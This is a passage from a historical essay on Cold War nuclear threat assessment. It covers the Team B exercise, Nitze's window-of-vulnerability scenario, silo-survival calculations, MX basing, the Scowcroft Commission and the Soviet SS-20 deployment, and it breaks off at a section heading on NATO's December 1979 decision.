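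The technical panels had a productive exchange with the government analysts, although they too had to work with gaps. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), which also includes minutes of later meetings, records the air-defence specialists' admission that they had too much data to evaluate in the time available. The accuracy specialists believed that Soviet guidance was better than the estimate allowed, but had no data on the quality of the guidance systems in the two newest large missiles.

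The third panel, led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, is the one most people mean by Team B. Its other members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Paul Wolfowitz of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. By the panel's own account, the organisers had deliberately chosen people who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The members had at most twelve weeks. At their first meeting, on 18 August 1976, they agreed that the existing estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions and that they would produce a "lawyer's brief". A week later Pipes told them that if they could interpret the evidence differently, they should make as strong a case as possible.

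Paul Nitze joined the panel as an adviser. Pipes had hoped to recruit him from the start, and the first list of possible briefings included one on *NSC 68*, the paper Nitze had overseen in 1950. Since then he had worked on the Gaither Report, held senior posts in the Pentagon under Kennedy and Johnson, and supported missile defence in the late 1960s because he thought the United States was losing ground. He helped negotiate SALT I, but left the American delegation in 1974 and became a leading critic of the next agreement.

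The three documents place the danger at different times. *NSC 68* put it in the mid-1950s, the Gaither panel put it around 1960, and Team B warned of a threat "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983". Each time the predicted danger was a few years off, so the government had to decide about new weapons before anyone could test the forecast. Nitze was only one of many contributors to the Gaither and Team B reports, and other authors had reached similar conclusions without him.

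### Mirror-imaging

*Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), by Pipes and his Team B colleagues, pointed out that American satellites and listening posts revealed a great deal about Soviet weapons but very little about what the weapons were for. It argued that nobody can interpret a count of missiles without some assumption about their purpose, whether stated or not. In the panel's view, the government's analysts had fallen into mirror-imaging, the assumption that Soviet leaders would behave as Americans would in their place.

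Most Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. According to Team B, the estimates had therefore assumed that Soviet leaders wanted enough weapons to deter an attack, would be content with parity, and would then prefer to spend more on civilians. In the 1960s, for example, the agencies mistakenly believed that Moscow did not want to match the American number of ICBMs.

The panel based its own account of Soviet aims on what it called "soft" evidence, such as military textbooks, party pronouncements and Russian history. It concluded that Soviet leaders still accepted the view of the Prussian strategist Clausewitz that war is an extension of politics. In the panel's view, they believed a nuclear war could be won, wanted the greatest superiority they could get, and ultimately sought "global Soviet hegemony". This was a very strong form of the deterrence model. The panel rejected the idea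 that Russian insecurity explained the buildup, arguing that Russia had probably invaded other countries more often than it had been invaded, and that a stronger Soviet Union would take more risks.

Team B also pointed to visible Soviet programmes, which it saw as preparation for winning a war. The Soviet Union had hardened more than 700 command posts and other facilities against nuclear attack, and was spending the equivalent of about a billion dollars a year on civil defence. Its ICBMs had a far greater throw-weight (the weight of warheads and related equipment a missile can deliver) than American ones. But a government that only feared an attack would also want its leaders and people to survive one. The Gaither panel had wanted shelters and hardened bases for the United States without thinking that it was planning a war.

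Contrary evidence hardly affected the panel's conclusion. The panel granted that Soviet leaders had usually backed away from confrontation with the United States, but attributed this to military weakness, which it believed was ending. When Soviet spokesmen told Westerners that nuclear war would destroy both sides, the panel assumed they were trying to influence foreign opinion. It treated Soviet interest in SALT as another way of competing. Any of these readings might have been correct, but together they meant that almost nothing the Soviet Union said or did, short of disarming, would have counted against the panel's view.

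In private the members were less united. Graham told the others in September that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. John Vogt, a retired Air Force general, disagreed. He thought Soviet leaders would rather avoid war and had built such large forces to make the United States hesitate to use nuclear weapons. One participant, whose name the CIA removed from the minutes before releasing them, thought American underestimates came in cycles and followed periods of overestimation. The panel's own history of the estimates began in 1962, just after the last overestimates.

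### Arguing from missing evidence

In 1975 the agencies judged that the Soviet Union had little chance of finding and tracking American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. The panel knew that Moscow was spending heavily on ways to detect submarines by means other than sound, such as the disturbance they cause in magnetic fields or in the water. Given this effort, the panel wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing.

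The panel had a good case that Americans understood the research too poorly to rule out success over ten years. The suggestion of a hidden system was much weaker, because a large research programme with no visible results is more likely to have failed, or not yet succeeded, than to have succeeded in secret. Air Force officers had made a similar argument in 1960 about ICBM sites that nobody could find. No Soviet system capable of tracking the American submarine force across the open ocean has come to light.

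The panel also read too much into a new estimate of Soviet defence spending. The CIA had doubled its estimate in May 1976, partly because of a source who had seen the Soviet budget for 1970. The panel took this as proof that the Soviet military did not have to compete seriously with civilians for resources. But the number of Soviet weapons had not changed, only their estimated cost. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, told Ford that the agencies had underestimated Soviet effort and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that this made "no difference in their force strength". If each missile cost twice as much as Americans had thought, the Soviet economy might reach its limits sooner.

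### Backfires and mobile missiles

The panel's forecast for the Backfire, a new swing-wing bomber, is easy to check. The CIA believed the aircraft was mainly for attacking targets around the edges of the Soviet Union, such as China, ships at sea and NATO bases in Europe. The panel acknowledged that there was plenty of evidence for this. The Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft, and its Backfire crews had practised refuelling very little. They had flown only fairly short missions, from bases that did not suggest attacks on America.

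The panel based its argument on what the Backfire could do. Every Backfire that Americans had seen could refuel in the air, and with two refuellings it could reach the United States. The US Air Force planned to use its FB-111 against Soviet targets in this way, although the FB-111 had a shorter unrefuelled range than even the lowest figure for the Backfire. This was a fair point about capability, but it was odd for critics of mirror-imaging to use it as evidence of Soviet intentions, because it assumed that Soviet commanders would use their bomber as Americans planned to use theirs.

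At the time, the Soviet Union had just over 20 Backfires in two operational units. The panel expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984", which it thought was more than nearby targets required. The Los Angeles Times (1993) puts the actual number in 1984 at 235. Reaching 500 would have taken about 65 new bombers a year, but the Soviets built closer to 30. According to The Space Review, the total eventually came close to 500, but the aircraft were divided between medium-range bombing and attacks on ships, much as the CIA had expected.

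The panel also worried about the SS-16, a mobile ICBM that shared its first two stages with the SS-20, a medium-range missile. It warned that in a crisis Soviet crews might add a third stage to their SS-20s and quickly gain a much larger intercontinental force. The panel forecast that the SS-16 programme would continue "apace", with several warheads on each missile, but in the SALT II treaty of 1979 the Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. The US government later suspected the Soviet Union of keeping some SS-16s at a test range, but the converted SS-20 force never appeared. The intelligence agencies agreed that the conversion was technically possible, but the panel was wrong to treat it as a likely part of a Soviet plan.

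### What the reviewers found

In February 1977 the staff who oversaw the intelligence agencies' work drafted an assessment, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). They had hoped for a well-documented alternative view but found the panel's "asserted, not documented". But after reviewing the estimates since 1960, they largely upheld the panel's charge of mirror-imaging. The staff concluded that the agencies had wrongly expected Soviet leaders to settle for rough parity and had too few experts with time to study Soviet writings. Analysts might have foreseen that the Soviets would want superior numbers if they had thought of the Soviet rocket forces as an extension of artillery. The staff found no mirror-imaging in the estimates on submarine detection and beam weapons, where analysts had discussed how the Soviet approach differed and reached their own conclusions. They also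 rejected the suggestion that analysts had played down the missile buildup of the 1960s to please policymakers.

The Senate committee published its findings a year later. It considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and said Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it found that the panel on Soviet objectives reflected "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", which settled its conclusions in advance, and that the panel had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of producing an alternative to the new one. The committee also faulted the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents. It recommended more outside reviews, by panels with a wider range of views.

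Three senators added their own statements. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that it made sense to ask sceptics why the estimates had been wrong, and that a similar experiment in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had tried to judge the quality of the two sides' work without deciding which was right.

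Moynihan's comparison to a lawyer's brief is the best argument for the way the panel was chosen. Pipes, who was still defending the panel's work in *Commentary* ten years later, could also point to its mandate, which was to find out whether there was a good case for a darker view. But a lawyer's brief is most useful when someone equally able argues the opposite. The government analysts held a wide range of opinions, and nobody had asked another group to argue that Soviet leaders were weaker or more frightened than the estimates suggested.

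The panel still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's 2025 *Intelligence Report of Team B* credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and warns that American analysts still make some of the same mistakes. That is a reasonable claim about method, and the CIA's own staff had accepted much of it. But the institute's excerpts from the report omit the sentence about choosing members for their sombre views and the panel's admission that it had worked hastily and the result had flaws.

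Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who had helped negotiate SALT, came to the opposite conclusion. He wrote in a 2003 essay on the estimates that nearly all the panel's criticisms had proved wrong, and that its corrections on specific points had always made the threat look bigger. Anne Cahn, who wrote *Killing Détente*, a book about the episode, was just as critical. She and the historian John Prados asked in *Team B*, a pair of articles in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whether the exercise had contributed to the American military buildup of the 1980s.

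Garthoff and Cahn have the stronger argument about Soviet weapons, since the panel's errors were nearly all overestimates. They are too harsh on the panel's charge of mirror-imaging, because the agencies had read American ideas about parity into Soviet plans. American files from 1976 cannot establish what Soviet leaders privately thought about winning a nuclear war.

### Effects on the estimates and on opinion

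On 26 December 1976 the *New York Times* reported that Team B had turned the official estimate around by 180 degrees. The Senate committee said this was incorrect. The estimates had already been growing more pessimistic. In 1975, under pressure from the advisory board, the agencies had given more space to Soviet intentions and to dissenting views. They had raised the "elusive question" of whether Moscow wanted superiority and warned that Soviet ICBMs could pose a major threat to the Minuteman force in the early 1980s.

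The changes that followed were mostly procedural. Bush told the advisory board that future estimates would label any comparison of American and Soviet strength and explain its basis. The agencies considered ways to use Soviet writings more systematically. President Jimmy Carter abolished the board in 1977, and his CIA director, Stansfield Turner, set up a National Intelligence Council to coordinate the estimates. Pipes's panel had suggested bringing in a new team of outsiders about every two years, but the Senate's criticism ended that plan.

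Team B probably had more influence on public debate. Even before the leak, its members had discussed how to reach a larger audience. Pipes wanted the board to release the report as widely as possible, and Nitze proposed writing separate papers at a lower level of secrecy. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would be used to discredit the team. Several members, including Pipes and Nitze, belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a new group that campaigned for higher defence spending.

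In February 1978 Moynihan wrote that the idea of a Soviet drive for superiority had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". He quoted Carter's secretary of defense, Harold Brown, who was puzzled about "why the Soviets are pushing so hard" to improve their nuclear forces, but thought it unsafe to assume that they only wanted to deter an attack.

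## The window of vulnerability, 1976–1983

In the late 1970s the argument over Soviet aims came to centre on about 1,000 American Minuteman missiles. The locations of their silos were known, and the Soviet Union was replacing many of its older ICBMs with missiles that carried several warheads and seemed far more accurate. Many American officials expected that by the early 1980s the Soviets could destroy nearly the whole Minuteman force, several years before the United States could field a comparable weapon. That gap of several years became known as the window of vulnerability.

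### Warheads, weight and accuracy

A missile with MIRVs carries a small powered platform, or bus, which separates from the rocket and releases the warheads one at a time, each on course for its own target. MIRVs greatly reduced the number of missiles needed to attack silos. An attacker who aims two warheads at each silo needs two single-warhead missiles per silo, but one missile with ten warheads can attack five silos. The United States had about 1,050 ICBM silos, so 210 such missiles could aim two warheads at each. According to Podvig, American analysts often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy 90 per cent of the American ICBM force this way and still have nearly 1,200 ICBMs in reserve.

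Throw-weight limits how many warheads a missile can carry and how powerful they can be. Friel (2012) gives throw-weights of 7,000 pounds and 15,000 to 20,000 pounds for the main Soviet missiles, 3.5 to 10 times that of a Minuteman. The Scowcroft Commission (President's Commission on Strategic Forces, 1983) put the throw-weight of the whole Soviet ICBM force at about four times the American total.

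A circular error probable (CEP) of 250 metres means that half the warheads land within 250 metres of the target. Against silos, improving accuracy helps more than increasing explosive power. Halving the CEP improves the odds of destroying a silo as much as making the bomb roughly eight times as powerful, which would double the distance at which its explosion destroys the silo.

### Nitze's scenario

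Paul Nitze gave the fear its best-known form in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, several months before he joined Team B, and he developed it in speeches and letters over the next four years. His argument, as *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes it, went roughly like this:

1. Soviet ICBMs destroy most of the Minuteman force in an attack that avoids American cities and uses only part of the Soviet arsenal.
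2. The president still has submarines and bombers. Submarine missiles are too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, so his main choice is to attack Soviet cities, where many people have already left or taken shelter.
3. The Soviet Union has kept enough missiles to destroy American cities in return.
4. The president gives in to save perhaps 100 million American lives.

Nitze worried more about how the possibility of a Soviet attack would affect a crisis than about the attack itself. He thought that if Soviet leaders believed an American president would eventually have to yield, they could take more risks, and the next crisis like the one over Cuba might end with an American retreat. He saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as an example of such risk-taking. According to the biography, however, Leonid Brezhnev invaded because he feared a government friendly to the United States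 on his border and thought he had little left to lose from bad relations with the West.

In a 1978 letter, Nitze also compared vulnerable missiles to the mobilisation timetables of 1914, which had pushed governments into war because each feared moving last. By that reasoning, exposed Soviet silos were as dangerous as exposed American ones. But Nitze wanted a new American missile and large cuts in Soviet throw-weight, and his biographer suspects that he confused stability with American superiority.

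### What the president would have left

The scenario depends on the president recognising that the Soviet attack is limited. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, cited estimates that an attack on American missile fields, bomber bases and submarine ports would kill 25 to 50 million people, many of them through radioactive fallout. At most 5 million of those deaths would come from attacks on missile shelters that the Air Force had not yet built. A president receiving reports of deaths on this scale might see little difference between this attack and one on cities. Soviet leaders would have to risk their country's destruction on the assumption that he would recognise the difference.

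He would also have many weapons left to fire. In a 1979 letter to Senator Frank Church, Nitze himself expected the United States to lose about 90 per cent of its ICBMs, 50 per cent of its bombers and 35 per cent of its submarine missiles. In 1983 the President's Commission on Strategic Forces counted about 5,000 warheads on American submarines, of which more than 3,000 would survive by Nitze's estimate. In 1980 the intelligence agencies judged that American forces other than ICBMs could destroy over 70 per cent of Soviet economic value.

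At a meeting with Jimmy Carter in July 1976, Nitze cited a much lower estimate, that by the mid-1980s American retaliation would kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. Harold Brown and Cyrus Vance, who became Carter's secretaries of defense and state, objected that this relied on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. Even if Nitze was right, more than eleven million people would die.

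It would also be hard to destroy both the silos and the bombers in one attack. Soviet submarines near the coast could hit bomber bases within minutes, while ICBMs from the Soviet Union took about half an hour to reach the silos. If Soviet commanders launched both kinds of missile at once, warheads would explode on the bomber bases at least 15 minutes before any reached the Minutemen, and the president could launch his missiles in between. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that everything arrived together, the bombers would have time to take off. The Scowcroft Commission concluded that the two forces were safer together than either would be alone. It admitted one exception, an attack that hit the silos before the bomber bases, but the bombers would escape in that case.

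### Launching before the warheads arrive

The president could also fire the Minutemen while the Soviet warheads were still in the air, so that the warheads would hit empty silos. Planners called this launch under attack, or launch on warning. Satellites could detect a Soviet launch almost immediately. According to documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), Henry Kissinger told the National Security Council in 1975 that Minutemen launched this way could by themselves cause 80 million Soviet casualties. He and the Pentagon's leaders wanted Moscow to be unsure whether the United States would do it.

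On 1 October 1979 the option entered the American war plan. William Odom, a military aide in Carter's White House, wanted to remove it. He thought the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack, and he pointed out that the American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. On 9 November American warning computers falsely reported a Soviet attack. Other sensors, including the satellites, showed no attack, but the incident supported his objection to relying on a few minutes of data.

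Pentagon analysts wrote in 1978 that the president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". In 1981 other defence officials doubted that he could decide that quickly. In one of the cases they studied, missiles from Soviet submarines could hit the American command system about three and a half minutes after breaking the surface, too soon for anyone to assess the warning, make a decision and send the order.

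Launch under attack could deter without being reliable, because no Soviet planner could be sure that the American missiles would still be in their silos. But Nitze called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, and he was right about the risk. Schelling had shown that a country afraid of missing an attack will accept weaker evidence of one. Fear of a Soviet first strike led the United States to adopt an option that made an accidental war more likely.

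### Whether he would yield

In August 1977 Brown reported to Carter on a conversation with Nitze. Nitze thought a war that killed 100 million Soviet citizens and 70 million Americans was distinctly different from one with the numbers reversed, and that the difference would affect American decisions. Brown disagreed, both because the two catastrophes were hard to tell apart and because the estimates were so uncertain. Jervis argued in a 1980 article that a lead in missiles after both sides had attacked military targets would be useful only if the war stopped there, which neither government could count on.

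The scenario also treats the two sides differently. After the first Soviet attack, each country could still destroy the other's cities. Nitze assumed that this threat would keep the American president from retaliating but would not have deterred the Soviet leaders from attacking in the first place. He justified the difference much as Team B did, by pointing to Soviet civil defence plans. Those plans were real, but they are weak evidence that the Soviet leaders would have risked their main cities on a guess that the president would not retaliate.

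McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in 1978 that Nitze's scenarios were "highly implausible" but that the problem of Minuteman vulnerability was "unpleasantly real". Many of Nitze's opponents likewise disputed what a Soviet attack could achieve but mostly accepted that the silos would soon be easy to destroy.

### How many silos would survive

To estimate how many silos an attack would destroy, analysts compared the CEP with the lethal radius *R*, the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo. A standard formula gives the chance that one warhead succeeds:

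*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²)

If *R* equals the CEP, half the warheads land close enough. If *R* is twice the CEP, fifteen in sixteen do. Because the ratio is squared, a modest error in estimating accuracy can greatly change the result.

Suppose that *R* is 300 metres, every missile works, and two warheads attack each silo without interfering with each other. With a CEP of 250 metres, each warhead has a 63 per cent chance of destroying the silo. The chance that both fail is 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14 per cent, so the attack destroys about 86 per cent of the silos. With a CEP of 400 metres, each warhead has only a 32 per cent chance, and the attack destroys about 54 per cent.

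The table shows the same calculation for the American estimates and for the figures Podvig found in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet defence official. The lethal radius is only illustrative, so the differences between rows matter more than the exact percentages.

| Soviet missiles | CEP | Silos destroyed by two warheads each | Survivors out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed missiles, American estimate of 1974 | 470 m | 43% | about 570 |
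| First MIRVed missiles, Soviet records | 650–700 m | 22–26% | about 740–780 |
| Improved missiles, American estimate | 220–280 m | 80–92% | about 80–200 |
| Improved missiles, Soviet records | 350–430 m | 49–64% | about 360–510 |

After Team B, American intelligence generally assumed a CEP of about 400 metres for the first MIRVed Soviet missiles. The old estimate of 470 metres had already overstated their accuracy, so the revision increased the error. Analysts made a larger mistake about the improved missiles that the Soviet Union began to test in October 1977. They had expected a new generation with a CEP of about 280 metres in the early 1980s. They apparently thought the improved missiles were that generation arriving early, and assumed they were at least as accurate as forecast. The Soviet Union did build missiles with a CEP of 220 metres, but it decided to develop them only in 1983 and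 deployed them in the late 1980s.

In 1981 US intelligence agencies estimated that a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman silos, and that it could destroy about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. Podvig repeated the calculation with the Soviet accuracy figures, the number of missiles actually deployed and a reliability of 85 per cent. He found that even in 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability credited to it in the early 1980s.

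Podvig's figures have uncertainties. Soviet engineers recorded a maximum error, which he divided by 2.3 to get the CEP. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, while an attack on American silos would have covered 8,000 to 9,000, so the missiles may have been less accurate in war than in the tests. On the other hand, simple models like his tend to understate what an attacker can do. His model reproduces the American results when he uses the American assumptions, so the disagreement comes from the accuracy and warhead figures and not from his method. In 1985 the American agencies themselves raised their estimate of the error of the SS-19, one of the main improved missiles, from about 220 metres to about 390.

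*The Nitze Scenario* still concludes that the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, gave Moscow a first-strike capability it could use in crises. The Soviet test records, which are better evidence, contradict this. But the American Minuteman missiles were more exposed than they had been in the 1960s, and an attack that destroyed half of them would have been a disaster.

American analysts also thought Soviet silos were much tougher than they were. Their estimates of the blast pressure a silo could withstand ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 pounds per square inch (psi). In 1979 the strongest Soviet silos could withstand 1,500 psi, and only 334 of the 1,398 were that strong. Another 520 could withstand only 30 psi. In 1978 American intelligence expected about 650 Soviet ICBMs to survive an American first strike, but Podvig estimates that about 300 would have survived one in 1979. Together, the two errors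 made American missiles look nearly defenceless and Soviet ones almost safe.

### Hiding the MX

The main American answer to the problem was the MX, a missile that weighed almost 100 tons, carried ten warheads, and was accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. But its size and number of warheads would make it an even better target than a Minuteman, so the Air Force needed somewhere safer to put it. Nitze had proposed in his 1976 article that missiles be moved at random among many cheap shelters, and Carter chose a version of this plan in the autumn of 1979.

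The plan called for 200 missiles and 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have a group of 23 shelters, about a mile apart. A large truck would move the missile and 22 decoys around the group, and the Soviet Union would have to attack all 23 shelters to be sure of destroying the missile. The decoys had to match the missile in every way that a Soviet sensor could detect, because if Soviet intelligence learned which shelters held missiles, the Soviet Union would need to attack only those 200. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the system would cost $37.2 billion to build and that construction might ruin thousands of square miles of rangeland.

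The number of shelters also depended on the number of Soviet warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that Soviet deployments would keep growing at the pace of the 1970s. Ensuring that 100 missiles survived would then require about 8,250 shelters by 1990 and about 12,500 by 1995, at a total cost of $82.6 billion. The government would have to decide on the larger system by 1983 or 1984, before it could know what the Soviet Union would build. A slow American programme might tempt the Soviet Union to add warheads to stay ahead.

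Soviet planners intended to stop at 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads. If they had kept 3,000 of these for other military targets, as the American study assumed, the original 4,600 shelters would have saved about 70 to 80 missiles, close to the goal of 100. But the Soviet Union could have changed its plans in response to the shelters. It had considered putting as many as 38 warheads on a version of the SS-18, though such a missile may not have been practical. The SALT II treaty, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, limited the SS-18 to ten. The GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that without a treaty the Soviet Union could build enough weapons to defeat the shelters. The shelter plan arose from distrust of Moscow, yet it worked best if Moscow kept to the treaty, which Nitze campaigned against. Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the invasion of Afghanistan, but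 both countries largely observed its limits for several years.

The shelter plan had little support. According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, critics on the left thought it destabilising and too expensive, while some on the right objected that arms control had dictated its design. Ronald Reagan abandoned the shelters in 1981. The Congressional Research Service (1981) listed the alternatives then under discussion, including missile defences, aircraft, small submarines and relying on the bombers and submarines the country already had. None could quickly close the window of vulnerability. The Office of Technology Assessment found that no way of basing the MX would protect a substantial number of missiles much before the end of the decade, by which time the window was supposed to have closed.

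In late 1982 Reagan proposed packing 100 MX missiles into silos so close together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones behind them. Nobody was sure this would work, and Congress withheld the money to produce the missile. In January 1983 Reagan asked Scowcroft's commission to find another way to base it.

### The Scowcroft Commission

The commission reported on 6 April 1983, after holding 28 full meetings and consulting more than 200 technical experts. Its members still believed that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the American silos, but they objected to judging the silos "in isolation". Planners had made the problem almost impossible to solve by trying to find one missile, in one kind of base, that could survive any attack without help from the bombers or submarines.

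The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability had started the alarm. For the longer term, it wanted a small, single-warhead missile that could be mobile. Two Soviet warheads might destroy an MX carrying ten warheads, so an attacker would need about 200 warheads to destroy 1,000 American warheads on MX missiles. If those 1,000 warheads were on single-warhead missiles in silos, the attacker would need about 2,000. The commission also wanted treaties to limit warheads instead of launchers. Negotiators had counted launchers because they were visible to satellites, but this had encouraged both sides to build large missiles with many warheads.

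This was good advice, but it fit poorly with the recommendation to deploy the MX at once. An MX in a vulnerable silo was a tempting target, and in a crisis the United States would have had reason to launch it early, which undermined the stability the commission wanted. The commission replied that 100 missiles were too few to threaten all the Soviet silos and hardened command posts. Their 1,000 warheads were fewer than the roughly 1,400 Soviet silos, but a Soviet planner would have counted them alongside the other American programmes.

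The most important of these was Trident II, a submarine missile that the commission wanted as soon as possible. It would be accurate enough to attack hardened targets, which earlier submarine missiles could not do well. A president who had lost his ICBMs could then strike back at Soviet silos from under the sea, which removed a main premise of Nitze's scenario and weakened the case for the MX. But to Moscow, American submarines had been weapons of retaliation, and Trident II would let them threaten the vulnerable silos that held much of the Soviet force. Jervis had thought the security dilemma would almost disappear if both sides relied on submarines, but that was less true once submarine missiles could destroy silos.

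### The bargaining case for the MX

The commission's best argument for the MX was that it would give the United States leverage in arms talks. Its members held that the Soviet Union had accepted the ABM Treaty in 1972 only because the United States had a missile defence programme. Moscow had a large advantage in heavy missiles and no reason to give it up if Washington cancelled the only new ICBM it could deploy in the 1980s. Carter's experience gave this argument some support, since he cancelled the B-1 bomber in June 1977, a few months after Moscow had rejected his proposals for deeper cuts, and got no Soviet concessions in return.

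The commission also argued that cancelling the missile after spending $5 billion on it would make the country look irresolute. This argument is much weaker, since it would justify finishing almost any expensive weapon.

Congress limited the silo-based MX force to 50 missiles, which entered service between 1986 and 1988. Trident II followed in 1990. The START I treaty of 1991 cut the Soviet Union's heavy missiles by half. In START II, signed in 1993 but never in force, the United States agreed to give up the MX in exchange for a ban on all land-based missiles with multiple warheads. This was roughly the trade the commission had hoped for, so the argument that the MX would help in arms negotiations is plausible. But the Soviet Union had new leaders and a failing economy by the time of START I, and it had dissolved before START II was signed, so no one can say how much the 50 missiles contributed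 to the result.

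## The SS-20 and NATO's missile decision, 1976–1987

While Americans argued about how many Minuteman silos would survive an attack, the Soviet Union was replacing the missiles it aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which could not reach most of the United States. In December 1979 NATO decided to base 572 new American missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles before the new ones arrived. The talks failed, and the first American missiles went into service at the end of 1983. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their missiles of this kind.

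### What the SS-20 was for

The SS-20 replaced two older missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, which had threatened Western Europe since about 1960. It carried three warheads, each with its own target, where the older missiles carried one. It was also more accurate, and it was mobile and easy to hide. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the first deployments to March 1976 and gives the range as 5,000 kilometres, enough to hit any point in Western Europe from Soviet territory. The SALT limits did not cover the SS-20 because they applied only to ranges of 5,500 kilometres or more. *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement* (Cary, 2019) cites a count from October 1983 of roughly 250 SS-20s aimed at Western Europe and 175 aimed at Asia.

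The Soviet Union had ordinary military reasons to replace the old missiles, which burned liquid fuel and in many cases stood at fixed sites that NATO could attack. A mobile missile was harder to destroy and so, by Schelling's reasoning, safer for both sides. Burr (2009), in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, summarises an August 1979 paper by Arva Floyd, a State Department analyst who thought Soviet planners saw the SS-20 as insurance in case their non-nuclear air attacks failed to destroy NATO's nuclear weapons.

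Many West German officials feared that the SS-20 would separate Western Europe from the United States, a danger they called decoupling. NATO relied on an American threat to use nuclear weapons if a Soviet invasion was succeeding. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, a president who carried out that threat might lose Chicago to save Hamburg. The SS-20 let Moscow threaten Western Europe without threatening the United States, and NATO had no comparable missile in Europe. As in Nitze's scenario, the main danger was that a government unsure it could retaliate would give way in a crisis.

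Older Soviet missiles could already destroy West German cities before the SS-20 arrived, and the doubt about American protection came from Soviet ICBMs. When American and West German officials met in October 1978, one of the Americans argued that the strategic situation had "not fundamentally changed", only perceptions of it. Walter Stützle of the West German defence ministry replied that "reality was changed". British diplomats thought the West Germans had overreacted, but still wanted new NATO missiles because they saw an ally's loss of confidence as a danger in itself.

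Former Soviet officials later gave evidence for both readings. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, includes a 1992 interview with Andrian Danilevich, a general who had helped write Soviet war plans. He said the old missiles were out of date, but also that the SS-20 had let the Soviet Union "hold all of Europe hostage". Burr suspects this was an exaggeration in hindsight. Danilevich added that the planners "did not anticipate some of the consequences", and that the American response had made them rethink the decision.

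Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, wrote instead that the military's experts had known the deployment was dangerous. He had a motive for blaming his predecessors, but both accounts could be true. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* reports Vitalii Kataev's recollection that the defence minister and the party secretaries for defence and arms production made the decision among themselves, without consulting experts, while the missile designers and factories pushed hard for it. Danilevich said that Brezhnev disliked even thinking about nuclear weapons and left military decisions to his defence minister. Some officers could therefore have foreseen a Western response without the decision-makers having to consider it.

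This testimony better supports the view that the arms industry pushed for the missile than the view that Moscow built it to split NATO. But the testimony consists of recollections, and the records of the decision remain closed. Soviet leaders may also have found a political use for the missile once they had it. Meetings with the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, convinced Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, that they wanted a means of blackmail.

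### Schmidt's complaint

On 28 October 1977 Schmidt gave a lecture in London that many historians treat as the start of the dispute. Much of it was about trade and the Third World, but he also argued that SALT was making the superpowers' long-range forces equal, and that Soviet advantages within Europe therefore mattered more (Schmidt 1977).

He was blunter in private. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany* records his complaint that SALT would restrict American cruise missiles, which could help defend Europe, but not the SS-20 or the Backfire bomber. Ten years later, in GBH's *Interview with Helmut Schmidt, 1987*, he said he had never feared decoupling. He had pressed Carter, without success, to include the SS-20 in SALT II. He worried that Washington and Moscow might limit the weapons aimed at each other and leave alone the ones aimed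 at Germany. He feared pressure from a rival, the Soviet Union, but the remedy he first asked for was a joint limit.

Washington was slow to respond. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, had approved advice to simply reassure the Europeans that existing forces protected them. The next year Carter asked the allies to support the neutron bomb, a short-range weapon meant to kill tank crews with radiation while doing less blast damage. Schmidt risked his standing in his party, the Social Democrats, to help arrange a compromise, but in the spring of 1978 Carter decided not to produce the bomb. NATO governments now badly needed to show they could agree on something.

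The new missiles were also partly an existing programme that needed a justification. The Village Voice's *Annals of the Age of Reagan*, an article from the time of the protests, argued that work on the Pershing II had begun before the SS-20 threat. Cary confirms that plans for both Pershing II and cruise missiles were under way under Nixon and Ford. The historian Tim Geiger thinks alarm over the SS-20 was still decisive, and this seems right for the decision to base the missiles in Europe. Without that alarm, few European governments would have accepted the political damage of hosting them.

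### The decision of December 1979

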